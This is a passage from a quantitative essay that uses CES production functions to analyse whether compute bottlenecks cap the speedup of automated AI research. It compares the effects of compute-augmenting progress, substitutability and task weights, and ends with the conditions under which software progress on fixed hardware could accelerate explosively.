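a change in the weight on compute is equivalent to a change in the factor that multiplies compute. Let γ fall from 0.5 to 0.4 at ρ = −0.4, so that the weight on labor rises to 0.6. The result is the same as keeping the old weights, multiplying compute by (0.4/0.5)^(1/ρ) = 1.75 and multiplying labor by (0.6/0.5)^(1/ρ) = 0.63. The ceiling rises 1.75-fold, from 5.7 to 9.9, just as it would if B had risen by that much. No such rewriting works for a change in ρ, since no constant multiplier can reproduce a different exponent at every mix of inputs.

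The algebra leaves open how far the weights move when a task changes hands. A model by Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, fills this gap. They treat an economy's output as a CES combination of many tasks, each of which either capital or labor performs, and study what happens as capital takes over more of them. To apply the model to AI research, let s be the fraction of tasks that compute performs. If each input is spread evenly over its own tasks, every compute task gets K/s and every labor task gets L/(1 − s). Up to a constant that sets today's pace to 1, the pace of research is

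Y = [s(K/s)^ρ + (1 − s)(L/(1 − s))^ρ]^(1/ρ)

which simplifies to

Y = [s^(1−ρ) · K^ρ + (1 − s)^(1−ρ) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here ρ describes how well more of one task makes up for less of another. It doesn't depend on whether labor or compute performs each task, so moving a task from one input to the other changes both weights but not σ.

Aghion and colleagues concluded from this, to their surprise, that when tasks are complements, automation has the same effect as making labor more productive and capital less so. This is because the same capital has to cover more tasks while workers concentrate on fewer. The effect is reversed if labor takes over tasks from compute. Compute then covers fewer tasks, which amounts to a rise in B, while the same researchers have to cover more.

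For example, if s falls from 0.5 to 0.4 at ρ = −0.4, the effect is the same as multiplying compute by 2.2 and labor by 0.53. For a lab with 100 times today's labor, the pace rises from 3.9 to 6.7 and the ceiling from 5.7 to 12. With today's labor, the pace would fall by 3%, so the lab would do better to leave those tasks to its chips for now. The condition that Aghion and colleagues give for automation to raise output applies here in reverse. Handing a task to labor raises the pace only if labor is more plentiful per task than compute, that is, if L/(1 − s) is greater than K/s.

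A shift of tasks is easy to mistake for a rise in σ because both have little or no effect today and a large effect once labor is abundant. But σ stays at 0.71 throughout this example, and the ceiling remains finite as long as there are tasks that only compute can do.

A one-off shift of tasks from compute to labor leaves σ unchanged, but σ rises if the lab can keep reassigning tasks as its labor grows. If labor could do all of compute's tasks equally well, the lab would move people until every task had the same amount of input. Output would then depend only on the sum K + L, making the two inputs perfect substitutes. Tadepalli finds that human researchers and AI systems also become perfect substitutes once AI can do enough of the tasks. More realistically, labor might be nearly as good as compute at some tasks and very poor at others. The lab would reassign the easiest tasks first and continue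 as labor became more plentiful, so σ for the lab as a whole would be higher than σ between tasks.

"Automating AI research" usually means that AI systems take over work from human researchers. Human and AI research work both belong to L, so this increases the supply of labor and doesn't affect s. Economists who study AI and growth also distinguish automation from substitutability. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek list an increase in capital's substitutability for labor and the automation of tasks as two different ways AI could raise output.

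### Doing a neural network's arithmetic by hand

In the Forethought post, Davidson describes a thought experiment that he tentatively credits to the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt. A neural network is a long series of multiplications and additions, so an unlimited number of AI researchers could do the arithmetic in their heads and simulate any experiment without a chip. Davidson grants that nobody could do this in practice, but he concludes that a negative ρ must be wrong in the absolute limit, because labor can in principle fully replace compute.

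In this example, the lab has only moved very far along its existing isoquant. This is not compute-augmenting progress, since the lab's chips do no more work than before, and no discovery has changed σ, because researchers already know how to multiply. The example does show that this isoquant cannot keep the shape of a CES curve with negative ρ along its whole length. Somewhere far out it must become a straight line that runs to the axis, and on that stretch σ is infinite.

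A rough calculation suggests how far out. Assume that a lab has 1,000 researchers who can each do one operation per second, and 100,000 chips that can each do 10^15. If the whole staff did nothing but arithmetic, they would add one part in 10^17 to the lab's compute. At ρ = −0.4 and γ = 0.5, putting anyone on arithmetic would be a waste until the lab had more than a trillion times today's labor. Beyond that point the pace is roughly

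Y ≈ 5.7 · (1 + L/10^17)

so it stays very close to the old ceiling until L approaches 10^17. Matching today's pace with no chips at all would take about 2 × 10^16 times today's labor.

AI researchers could calculate faster than people, but they also run on chips, and a language model uses vastly more operations to multiply two numbers than the multiplication requires. A lab with that many AI researchers would do far better to run the experiments directly on some of the chips those researchers use, which would simply raise K.

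Davidson takes the example as one reason to treat values of ρ very close to zero as seriously as those in the range of economic estimates. The example supports this only weakly, because labor could replace compute in the limit even if a lab had ρ = −0.4 and a ceiling of 5.7 at every scale it might actually reach. A method that lets a thousand or a million times today's labor do without most experiments would be better support.

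## The speedup ceilings compared with numbers

A higher B, a higher ρ or a lower γ can each raise a speedup ceiling from 5.7 to 32, but a lab with the same amount of labor would work at a very different pace in each case. The illustrative calculations below again start from K = 1, γ = 0.5 and ρ = −0.4, which are chosen for convenience rather than measured. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ for AI companies, but Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive, so they don't provide better values.

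### Three routes to a ceiling of 32

The starting ceiling is 0.5^(−2.5), or 5.66. Any one of these changes raises it to exactly 32:

- B rises from 1 to 5.66.
- ρ rises from −0.4 to −0.2, which takes σ from 0.71 to 0.83.
- γ falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and the weight on labor rises to 0.75 so that the two still sum to 1.

The table shows the pace of research relative to today's, with today's mix as the baseline throughout.

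| Case | Today's labor | 10 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 1 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Higher B (5.66) | 2.1 | 7.4 | 23.8 | 32 |
| Higher ρ (−0.2) | 1 | 2.8 | 10.4 | 32 |
| Lower γ (0.25) | 1 | 4.5 | 20.7 | 32 |

For the entry with the higher B and ten times the labor, B^ρ is 5.66^(−0.4) = 0.5 and L^ρ is 10^(−0.4) = 0.398. Adding half of each gives 0.25 + 0.199 = 0.449, and raising that to the power −2.5 gives the entry's value, 7.4.

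Only the higher B speeds up research with today's labor. With ten times the labor, it triples the starting pace, while the higher ρ adds 13%. The effect of the lower γ is between these two. By the algebra for changing weights, lowering γ is equivalent to raising B to 5.66 and dividing labor by 2.76, so a lab with the lower γ needs 2.76 times as much labor to match a lab with the higher B.

The higher ρ never catches up at any finite amount of labor. To see why, write x for L^(−0.2), which is below 1 whenever the lab has more labor than today. The three formulas then become:

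- Higher B: Y = (¼ + ½x²)^(−2.5)
- Lower γ: Y = (¼ + ¾x²)^(−2.5)
- Higher ρ: Y = (½ + ½x)^(−5) = (¼ + ½x + ¼x²)^(−2.5)

The exponent is negative, so a smaller bracket means a faster pace. For x between 0 and 1, the first bracket is the smallest and the last is the largest. All three shrink to ¼ as x goes to zero, so they share a ceiling of 32.

The value of B that would give the same pace as the higher ρ is 1.2 with ten times today's labor, 1.6 with 100 times, 2.3 with 1,000 times and 4.2 with a million times. It approaches 5.66 as labor grows without limit. A rise in ρ therefore works like a compute-augmenting factor that grows as the lab adds labor.

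### How much labor it takes to get near the ceiling

Let f be the fraction of the ceiling that a lab wants to reach. Setting Y equal to f times the ceiling and solving for labor gives

L = B · K · [γ(f^ρ − 1)/(1 − γ)]^(1/ρ)

| Case | Ceiling | Labor for half the ceiling | Labor for 90% of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 5.7 | 17 | 2,600 |
| Higher B | 32 | 98 | 14,700 |
| Lower γ | 32 | 270 | 40,500 |
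| Higher ρ | 32 | 13,750 | 228 million |

So a speedup of 16 takes about 98 times today's labor if the ceiling rose through B, and about 13,750 times if it rose through ρ. Multiplying B by any factor multiplies the labor needed to reach a given fraction of the ceiling by the same factor, because more people are needed to use the larger effective stock of compute. Raising ρ changes the exponent in the formula, so the labor requirement grows much faster.

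Replacing a few thousand people with millions of AI researchers would increase a lab's labor roughly a thousandfold. That would bring the lab with the higher B to 74% of its ceiling, but the lab with the higher ρ to only 33%. Doubling labor again would raise the pace of the lab with the higher ρ by 14%, compared with 7% for the lab with the higher B and 4% at the starting values. Substitutability plays the same role in Cunningham and colleagues' model, where it controls how fast the benefit of better AI researchers falls off as experiment compute becomes the bottleneck.

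### Early and late in automation

Labor per unit of compute may not rise very far while AI systems take over the first large part of research work. METR estimates that it rises 10- to 100-fold over the period its model covers, and hardly at all in the slower scenarios, where compute grows about as fast as labor. METR gives this as a reason for using the simpler Cobb–Douglas function (ρ = 0) instead of the AI Futures Project's estimate of about −0.15. The simplification makes little difference for a 10-fold increase. With γ at one half and ten times the labor, ρ = −0.15 gives a pace of 2.9 and ρ = 0 gives 3.2. With 100 times the labor, the figures are 6.8 and 10, a difference that might matter to a forecaster.

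Davidson makes a similar point in Forethought's post. He thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, and that the choice within this range makes little difference until labor has grown about 100,000-fold. That threshold seems too high. At 1,000 times today's labor, ρ = −0.2 gives a pace of 10 and ρ = 0 gives 32, already a threefold difference. He is right about the very early stages, when even a large error in ρ has little effect on a forecast. An error in B affects the forecast from the start, since B = 5.66 doubles the pace before the lab has added anyone.

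A forecaster who looks only at ceilings can misjudge which of two labs will be faster. Suppose one lab makes its compute 32 times as productive (B = 32) and keeps ρ at −0.4, while another leaves B at 1 and raises ρ to −0.1. Their ceilings are 181 and 1,024. But with 1,000 times today's labor, the first lab works at 103 times today's pace and the second at 18 times. The second lab takes the lead only when both have about 16 million times today's labor, so it stays behind if AI researchers never supply that much.

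Readers cannot tell from a single forecast of the speedup from automation which effect the forecaster has in mind. Davidson and Houlden (*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, 2025) define full automation as the same 900-fold increase in labor that the interviewers asked AI researchers about. They expect software progress to initially speed up 2- to 32-fold, with a median of 8. With 900 times the labor, all four cases in the first table fall within that range, with paces from 4.8 to 23.5.

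Their median of 8 fits ρ = −0.255 with B = 1 and ρ = −0.4 with B = 1.7 equally well, but the first pair gives a ceiling of 15 and the second a ceiling of 9.7. To distinguish between them, a forecaster would have to predict what happens with much more labor or with more chips. Davidson and Houlden themselves set σ to 1 after the initial jump, so their model has no compute ceiling.

### When labor produces the augmentation

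In the first table B rises to 5.66 without anyone doing the work. In practice researchers have to find the better algorithms and learn to choose better experiments. *TastyBench*, a post about measuring research taste in language models, describes taste as a "compute efficiency multiplier", and a lab with more and better AI researchers would presumably have more of it. A simple way to include this is to let B depend on labor:

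B = L^ε

The exponent ε is the percentage by which B rises when labor rises by 1%. At ε = 0.3, ten times the labor doubles B. This value is illustrative and is not based on any measurement of how much compute extra AI thinking saves. Tadepalli also assumes constant elasticities when he models how better technology raises the research input from each unit of inference compute.

Here B = L^ε represents methods that a larger workforce discovers and the whole lab then uses. The formula describes only a single point in time, whereas a fixed workforce would keep discovering methods year after year. In *Modeling a constant-compute automated AI R&D process*, the multiplier on compute therefore depends on the ideas accumulated so far.

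The research formula becomes

Y = [γ(L^ε · K)^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

With ε = 0.3, ρ = −0.4 and 1,000 times today's labor, B reaches 7.9. The ceiling is then 45, and the lab's pace is 32. A Cobb–Douglas function with B fixed at 1 also gives 32. Anyone who saw only this result would conclude that ρ was zero and compute was no bottleneck, even though ρ was −0.4.

| Labor | ρ = −0.4, B = 1 | ρ = −0.4, B = L^0.3 | ρ = 0, B = 1 | Apparent σ when B = L^0.3 |
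|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 3.2 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 3.9 | 12 | 10 | 0.87 |
| 1,000 | 4.9 | 32 | 32 | 0.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.6 | 339 | 1,000 | 0.98 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | no ceiling | no ceiling | 1 |

The close match at 1,000 is partly luck, because the two curves cross just beyond that point. It also depends heavily on ε. With 1,000 times the labor, the pace is 9.2 at ε = 0.1, about what a ρ of −0.23 would give, and 102 at ε = 0.5. The elasticity of substitution in the last column drifts toward 1, and that doesn't depend on where the curves cross.

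To derive this, start from the marginal rate of substitution, F_K/F_L. An extra researcher now contributes twice, once directly and once by raising B, so F_L has two parts. Working through the derivatives gives

F_K/F_L = (L/K) / (ε + s), where s = [(1 − γ)/γ] · (L/(BK))^ρ

The quantity s is the labor term in the research formula divided by the compute term. As long as ε is below 1, B grows more slowly than L, so L/(BK) keeps rising as the lab adds labor. Since ρ is negative, s then shrinks toward zero. At K = 1 and γ = 0.5 it is 1 with today's labor, 0.14 with 1,000 times as much and 0.02 with a million times. What remains is

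F_K/F_L → L/(εK)

or, the other way up, F_L/F_K → ε·K/L. The marginal rate of substitution is now proportional to L/K, so a 1% rise in labor per unit of compute raises it by 1%. The elasticity of substitution compares exactly these two percentages, so it equals 1. The parameter ρ has dropped out of the expression, although it still has its old value inside the formula.

A lab that is very short of compute gets almost nothing from another researcher's direct work, but the extra researcher still raises B slightly. A 1% increase in labor always raises B by 0.3%, however many researchers the lab already has. This constant percentage return is the defining property of a Cobb–Douglas function.

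The two versions respond similarly to added labor but not to added chips. If a lab with 1,000 times today's labor also doubles its chips, the pace rises from 32 to 58 with B = L^0.3, but only to 45 with ρ = 0. With today's labor and 100 times the chips, the pace is 3.9 with B = L^0.3 and 10 with ρ = 0. When the workforce is fixed, the pace in the B = L^0.3 version has a ceiling even with unlimited chips, because there is no new labor to use them.

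This difference is relevant to a disagreement between forecasters. METR's note reports that Eli Lifland rejected the Cobb–Douglas function for the AI Futures Model because it implies infinite progress from infinite compute with constant labor, which he found implausible. The note responds that a 100- to 1,000-fold speedup from infinite compute seems plausible enough. A negative ρ combined with labor-produced augmentation would address his objection while still letting unlimited labor speed up research without limit.

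### A precedent in growth economics

Davidson's explanation, borrowed from Charles Jones, rests on a closely related result for whole economies. In *Growth, Capital Shares, and a New Perspective on Production Functions*, Jones (2003) wanted to explain why capital and labor are hard to substitute in most estimates but appear to follow a Cobb–Douglas function in the long run. He treats a production technique as an idea, with one number that multiplies capital and another that multiplies labor. Each technique suits a particular ratio of the two inputs and works poorly at others, so its σ is low. In his model, researchers draw new techniques at random.

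If both numbers follow Pareto distributions, in which ever better techniques exist but become rarer at a steady proportional rate, the best techniques available at each ratio trace out a Cobb–Douglas function. Jones tested this by drawing 300 techniques in a simulation. In theory, 1% more capital per worker should raise output per worker by a third of a percent, and in the simulation it raised output by 0.336%. He then simulated 100 years of growth in which each technique had a ρ of −1. As capital accumulated, output followed one technique's curve for a while and then jumped to another's.

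All techniques in Jones's model share the same ρ but differ in the factors that multiply their inputs. The higher long-run elasticity comes from the search for new techniques. The same mechanism operates in the lab with B = L^ε, but there the improvement follows from an assumed exponent rather than a distribution of ideas.

The roles of the inputs are reversed, however. In Jones's economy, capital accumulates, and *The Shape of Production Functions and the Direction of Technical Change* (Jones 2005), the published version, finds that long-run technical change augments labor, the other input. In a lab where the supply of AI researchers grows and the stock of chips is fixed, the corresponding result would be progress that augments compute.

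This gives a more definite meaning to Davidson's suggestion that AI researchers might quickly reorganize research and bring ρ close to zero. They might do it by repeatedly finding methods that need less compute, without changing the substitutability of any one method. How far that could go depends on how many such methods exist.

### A cap on B

A Pareto distribution has no upper limit, and neither does L^0.3. Real compute savings may run out. Suppose that B rises as L^0.3 until it reaches 10 and then stops. That happens at about 2,150 times today's labor, when the pace is 43. From there B is constant, σ falls back to 0.71, and the ceiling returns at

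10 × 5.66 = 56.6

With 10,000 times today's labor, the capped lab works at 49 times today's pace and the uncapped lab at 75 times. With a million times today's labor, they work at 55 and 339 times today's pace. The two labs are identical up to 2,150 times today's labor, so a forecaster could not have predicted the difference from data below that point. Labor-produced augmentation removes the ceiling only while B keeps rising.

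A gradual slowdown is more realistic than a sudden stop, but it ends at the same ceiling. In Davidson and Houlden's own model, the returns to software research decline steadily with each doubling of software efficiency, reaching zero at a fixed limit. They put that limit between a million and 10^16 times the efficiency of the first AI systems that fully automate research. About four orders of magnitude of that gain would make AI training as efficient as human learning. They derive the rest from a list of possible further gains, which they admit involves a fair amount of guesswork.

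If just the gains up to human efficiency carried over fully to experiments, B could reach 10,000 and the ceiling would be about 57,000. At ε = 0.3, a lab would need about 20 trillion times today's labor to get B that high, so the cap would hardly matter. The cap could be far lower for near-frontier experiments, because more efficient algorithms do not raise B there. A cap near 10 is easier to imagine for them.

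## Which effect the common arguments about compute bottlenecks describe

People usually argue about compute bottlenecks in words, and a phrase such as "more efficient experiments" could refer to B, ρ or L. Two tests help to tell them apart, and both involve imagining what a lab would gain from a new research method.

The today's-lab test is whether the method would speed up research with the lab's current staff and chips. A higher B or more productive labor would speed it up, but a higher ρ would not, because it leaves the pace at today's mix of labor and compute unchanged.

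The extra-chip test is whether a method would make one more chip more valuable to a lab with unlimited labor. Such a lab's pace is proportional to its stock of chips, so a method passes only if it raises the speedup ceiling, as a higher B or ρ does. The test must assume unlimited labor because, when labor is limited, raising people's productivity also makes an extra chip more valuable, since they need more chips to work with, even though it doesn't raise the ceiling. With today's staff, γ = 0.5 and ρ = −0.4, doubling the output of each unit of labor makes an extra chip 57% more valuable, whereas doubling B makes it only 19% more valuable.

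The tests do not distinguish every case. Neutral progress (T) passes both, as B does, but it also saves labor. A lower γ behaves like a higher ρ. If a lab only applies more labor to methods it already knows, L has risen and the tests do not apply.

### Cheaper experiments

In Forethought's post, Davidson gives seven reasons to expect milder bottlenecks in AI research than economic estimates of ρ imply, roughly in ascending order of importance. Two of them are that ρ is hard to estimate and that forecasters have to extrapolate far beyond the data. These concern only the quality of the evidence, not a change in how research works, so they support wider uncertainty in both directions rather than a higher ρ. Whitfill points out that σ may not stay constant. If it started above 1 and later fell below 1, research could accelerate for a while and then stall.

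The distinction between B and ρ matters most for Davidson's argument that the real bottleneck is the number of experiments. More efficient algorithms raise that number, so the input that sceptics hold constant is growing. He suggests that forecasters can allow for this by raising ρ, or by keeping ρ and counting experiments instead of compute.

The tests favor counting experiments. Today's lab could use the additional runs immediately, and every chip it bought later would also support more runs, both of which are properties of B.

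The two treatments also give different forecasts. Suppose better algorithms let a lab run 5.66 times as many experiments on the same chips. A forecaster who counts experiments sets B to 5.66, which gives a ceiling of 32. A forecaster who adjusts ρ instead has to raise it to −0.2 to get the same ceiling.

| Treatment | Today's labor | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
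| Count experiments (B = 5.66) | 2.1 | 16 | 24 | 32 |
| Raise ρ to −0.2 | 1 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| Both | 2.2 | 19 | 40 | 181 |

With the higher ρ, the forecaster misses most of the gain until labor is extremely abundant. The adjusted ρ also goes out of date if the compute needed per experiment halves again. B then doubles and the ceiling rises to 64, but the forecaster has to choose a new ρ, −0.17, to match that ceiling.

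Applying both treatments to one discovery counts it twice and gives a ceiling of 181. Davidson offers them as alternatives, so he avoids this mistake here. Using both would be right only if each change had its own cause, such as runs that need less compute and a new way of coordinating thousands of analysts.

### Where Davidson's range for ρ comes from

Double counting is harder to avoid with Davidson's own estimate. He thinks a ceiling below 10 is implausible and one below 30 "kinda implausible". He derives his range of −0.2 to 0 for ρ from these ceilings, which correspond to ρ of −0.3 and −0.2 at γ = 0.5.

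Davidson bases his view of the ceiling on conversations with AI researchers and on thinking through what a lab could do with abundant labor. It could run smaller experiments, design them better, stop them early, have better ideas and optimize every part of its software. He notes that much of this has no clear counterpart in a washing machine factory, which is a good reason not to borrow ρ from manufacturing. But most of these changes save compute in each experiment, so they raise B. Setting ρ = −0.4 and B = 5.3 also gives a ceiling of 30.

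His range for ρ therefore covers everything that abundant labor would do, including its effect on B, which is a legitimate way to summarize the effect in one number. But a forecaster who took ρ = −0.2 from him and then added a saving from early stopping would count that saving twice. The range also depends on γ. At γ = 0.3, a ceiling of 30 requires a ρ of only −0.35.

Forecasters who list gains separately seem to overcount. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, multiplied their guesses for each way superhuman AI researchers could speed up research and got a factor of 417. They thought this was too high and used 25, which two other methods supported. They also report that when the five researchers in Forethought's interviews estimated the overall speedup directly, the geometric mean was about 5, whereas their estimates for individual factors multiplied to about 14. Overlap between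 factors probably explains part of the gap, since a lab that avoids a bad run by choosing experiments better cannot save the same compute again by stopping that run early.

### Smarter and faster researchers

Economists estimate ρ from changes in the number of workers, so their estimates don't measure the effect of workers becoming smarter or thinking faster. Davidson takes this as a reason to raise ρ for AI research. However, better researchers would speed up today's lab, so by the first test the gain should not be modeled as a higher ρ.

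If researcher quality only multiplies L, it cannot raise the ceiling. The survey of eight researchers that Davidson cites seems to contradict this. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked friends with experience at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and the median estimate was that a company whose researchers were all as good as the best would progress 6.25 times as fast as one whose researchers were all median. This exceeds the ceiling of 5.66 at ρ = −0.4.

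The comparison is misleading, though, because the ceiling is relative to today's lab, which does not consist entirely of median researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that the lab's pace is halfway, in proportional terms, between those of the all-median and all-best companies. The all-median company would then work at 0.4 times today's pace and the all-best one at 2.5 times, well below the ceiling. If quality only multiplied labor, one of the best researchers would have to count as 53 median ones at ρ = −0.4, or 39 at ρ = 0. Both numbers are large, but they are so close that the survey provides little evidence about ρ. At γ = 0.5, it excludes only values below −0.76, for which the ceiling is under 2.5.

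The respondents' breakdown of the best researchers' advantage is more informative than the total. They attributed a 3.25-fold difference to experiment selection alone. Better selection saves labor as well as compute, so this part of the advantage belongs in T and raises the ceiling.

Kokotajlo and Lifland in effect treat the whole 2.5-fold gain this way, because they multiply it by the speedup from having 900 times the labor. If the best researchers instead counted as 11 times today's labor, as a 2.5-fold gain requires at ρ = −0.4, a lab that already had 900 times today's labor would gain only about 10% from them. Whether the gain is assigned to L or T therefore makes no difference in today's lab but a very large one after automation. Kokotajlo and Lifland also believe that experiment selection could improve at least 1,000-fold beyond the best humans. They base this on seeing no sharply diminishing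 returns at the top of the human range, which is weak evidence for such a long extrapolation.

Thinking speed is closer to pure labor, and the estimates for it do exceed the ceiling. Kokotajlo and Lifland start from an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, adjust it for the heavier use of compute in frontier research, and guess that a lab with a tenth of its compute would work at 40% of its present pace. Researchers who think 30 times as fast have a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of thinking. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that this would cut progress per hour of thinking to 22% of today's level, so the lab would work at about 7 times today's pace (30 × 0.22).

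If γ is one half, no ρ from −0.4 to 0 gives a 7-fold speedup from 30 times the labor. Even at ρ = 0, the speedup is only 5.5-fold. A lower γ fits the poll much better. With γ = 0.3 and ρ = −0.4, a tenth of the compute gives 39% of the pace, 30 times the labor gives 6.3 times the pace, and the ceiling is 20. The poll is far too small to establish that γ is 0.3, but it shows that someone who finds a ceiling of 5.7 too low could lower γ instead of changing ρ, and that γ deserves more attention than Davidson gives it.

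### Harder cases

Some ways of saving compute could belong under more than one heading, depending on how the lab does it.

One common argument is that AI systems could save compute by stopping failing experiments early. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, even medium-sized experiments at leading companies commonly run overnight with nobody watching. Having AI systems watch them would only add to L, whereas a program that reliably recognizes failing runs would raise B. They guess that reducing waste of all kinds, including by catching bugs before a run starts, would speed up research by 1.2 to 2 times. Adding this speedup to B would count it twice if the forecaster's estimate of ρ is based on what unlimited labor could achieve, because that estimate already includes it.

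Predicting the result of an experiment instead of running it can affect any of the parameters. Suppose that one idea in ten works, and that a model needing little labor or compute can discard half of the bad ideas without losing any good ones. The lab then needs 5.5 runs to find a success instead of 10, so B is 1.8, and today's staff can use the model right away. If each prediction instead takes a team of experts several weeks, the method doesn't help today's lab and is useful only when labor is abundant. In that case, using it is a movement along the isoquant if the lab already knew how to do it, and a rise in ρ if it did not. If predictions become good enough to replace a whole category of test runs, labor does a task that used to require compute, which lowers γ.

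Davidson's final argument, about research that needs little compute, is that CES is a "weakest link" model, in which one scarce input limits total output, while AI research may have several routes to better systems and need only one to work. One researcher Forethought interviewed mentioned better prompting and scaffolding, which is software that lets a model work through a task in many steps. The researcher also said that fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model to a special purpose, is limited more by talent than by compute.

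This argument does support a higher ρ for the lab as a whole, even if ρ is low on every route. For example, suppose a lab's main research program has γ = 0.5 and ρ = −0.4. The lab could move everyone to a second program with the same ρ but a γ of only 0.1, which today would yield a fifth of the progress. The two programs become equally productive at about 30 times today's labor, so the lab has no reason to switch before then. With 1,000 times today's labor, the main program would run at 4.9 times its current pace, with a ceiling of 5.7, while the second would run at 21 times that pace, with a ceiling of 63. Like a higher ρ, the option to switch makes no difference at today's level of labor but greatly speeds up progress when labor is abundant. The conclusion still depends on whether progress on the second route can substitute for progress on the first. Better scaffolding, for instance, might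 improve what a model can do for a while, after which further gains would require a better model.

Davidson sees this choice among routes as another version of Jones's explanation for why σ is higher in the long run. That explanation combines two effects. Firms that switch to known methods move along a flatter long-run isoquant, while firms that invent methods needing less of the scarce input raise the equivalent of B.

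Jones's result that σ reaches 1 in the long run also depends on labor-saving and capital-saving improvements being statistically independent, as Growiec (2006) shows. Without independence, the long-run function can be an ordinary CES function with σ different from 1. In AI research the two kinds of improvement could easily be related, since a simplification might save both coding and compute, and a method that avoids large runs might require much more analysis.

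### The sceptics' replies

Davidson anticipates the objection that only near-frontier experiments count. More efficient algorithms do not let a lab run more of those, so they would fail both tests and B would not rise.

Some evidence supports this reply. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* finds that some advances give little benefit in small models or make them worse. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes a study that compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older type of network called the LSTM. A modern transformer matched the LSTM's quality with 6.3 times less compute in runs of 10^15 operations and 26 times less in runs 30 times as large. The saving extrapolates to over 20,000-fold at 10^23 operations, although the largest runs in the study used only 10^18.

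These numbers also partly support Davidson's answer that labs can extrapolate from small runs. A lab comparing the two designs at 10^15 and 3 × 10^16 operations would have seen that the transformer was better and that its lead was growing. Small experiments fail only for ideas that look useless or harmful until a model is large, and nobody knows what share of important ideas are like this.

Epoch AI uses the same evidence to raise a different worry, about the size of training runs rather than about experiments. If a few old discoveries help more as training runs get larger, then some of what analysts have measured as software progress came from building larger models. That part would disappear on fixed hardware, whatever the values of B and ρ. Epoch AI notes that this applies less to gains from better training data, and that AI capabilities had recently improved without much growth in training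 compute.

Sceptics can also accept that B rises but argue that the savings will soon run out. Some researchers in Forethought's interviews expected little from better experiment selection or use of chips. One said that people are already good at choosing experiments and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone could be. Another view was that labs already use their chips very efficiently, especially in large experiments. Labs also find most bugs at small scale before they start a large run. This suggests that the savings will be smallest in the experiments that use the most compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that superhuman coders could gain a factor of 1.2 to 2 from reducing waste and another 1.2 to 2 from running smaller experiments. If both are gains in B, together they multiply it by 1.4 to 4 and put the ceiling between 8 and 23, still below the 30 that Davidson considers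 a plausible minimum.

Finally, the ceiling may simply be low. Davidson concedes that a sceptic could "bite the bullet" and accept this, and thinks the position worth exploring. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) goes furthest, making the simplifying assumption that algorithmic progress depends on experiment compute alone. This amounts to γ = 1 and a ceiling of 1, so extra researchers would add nothing. The interviews are better evidence. One researcher reported that experiments were already queuing for compute and expected no enormous speedup from more labor. The lowest estimates in the interviews were around 2 even with 900 times the labor, so at least some people with experience at leading labs find a ceiling below 10 plausible.

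The two sides disagree less in their forecasts than in their arguments. Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that software progress will at some point multiply effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware. The Epoch AI newsletter, which predicts strong compute bottlenecks, puts the chance of progress that fast at about 15%.

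## Whether software progress can accelerate on fixed hardware

A speedup ceiling limits how fast a lab can improve its software with a given amount of effective compute. Progress could still keep accelerating once AI systems do the research, because each improvement changes the inputs to the next one. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, and it may let them run more experiments too.

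The law of motion, dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F^λ, can represent this feedback if research effort, F, grows along with software, A. Suppose the right side is then proportional to A^p. At p = 1, software doubles at a steady rate. At p = 0.5, each doubling takes 1.4 times as long as the one before, so progress slows. At p = 1.5, each doubling takes 71% as long as the one before, and infinitely many doublings would take a total of 3.4 times as long as the first. Real software would reach some limit before then. A software intelligence explosion requires p to stay above 1 for as long as it lasts.

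### When software improves only AI labor

Whitfill and Wu imagine an AI system that can replace a human researcher one for one and takes c units of compute to run. A lab with inference compute K_inf can run A · K_inf/c copies of it. Adding H human researchers gives

L = H + A · K_inf/c

Only A changes, and B stays at 1. Once the copies far outnumber the humans, labor grows in proportion to A while experiment compute stays constant. The effect on research effort depends on σ.

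- With σ below 1, effort can never exceed γ^(1/ρ) · K, however large A becomes. F therefore levels off, p falls to φ, and explosive growth requires φ > 1.
- With σ equal to 1, F = K^γ · L^(1−γ) grows as A^(1−γ). The condition is φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1.
- With σ above 1, the compute term becomes negligible and F grows in proportion to A. The condition is φ + λ > 1.

If φ is below 1, these conditions can be written in terms of the returns to research effort, r = λ/(1 − φ). When σ is above 1, an explosion requires r > 1. When σ equals 1, it requires (1 − γ)r > 1, so r must exceed 2 if γ = 0.5. When σ is below 1, no value of r produces an explosion.

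If φ were above 1, a fixed staff of human researchers could produce explosive growth without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. Cunningham and colleagues cite research that supports this view: in fields from agriculture to semiconductors, φ is well below 1, so steady progress has required ever more research. In this version of the model, an explosion is therefore plausible if σ is above 1 and implausible if it is below. Whitfill and Wu's estimates of σ fall on both sides of 1.

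Compute can become a bottleneck long before research effort reaches its ceiling. At γ = 0.5 and ρ = −0.4, if a lab has 100 times today's labor, adding 1% more raises research effort by only 0.14%. Progress would accelerate from that point only if r were above 7.

### When better software also makes experiments cheaper

In a comment on the forum version of Whitfill and Wu's paper, Davidson objected that an explosion is plausible even with σ below 1. If software becomes twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many AI researchers and also twice as many experiments. Leaving out human labor and the constant c, the law of motion becomes

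dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F(A · K, A · K_inf)^λ

Doubling both inputs of F doubles its output, so A can move outside:

dA/dt = θ · A^(φ+λ) · F(K, K_inf)^λ

The last factor is a constant whose size depends on σ, so σ still affects how fast software improves, but it no longer affects the exponent on A. The condition for explosive growth is φ + λ > 1, whatever the value of σ.

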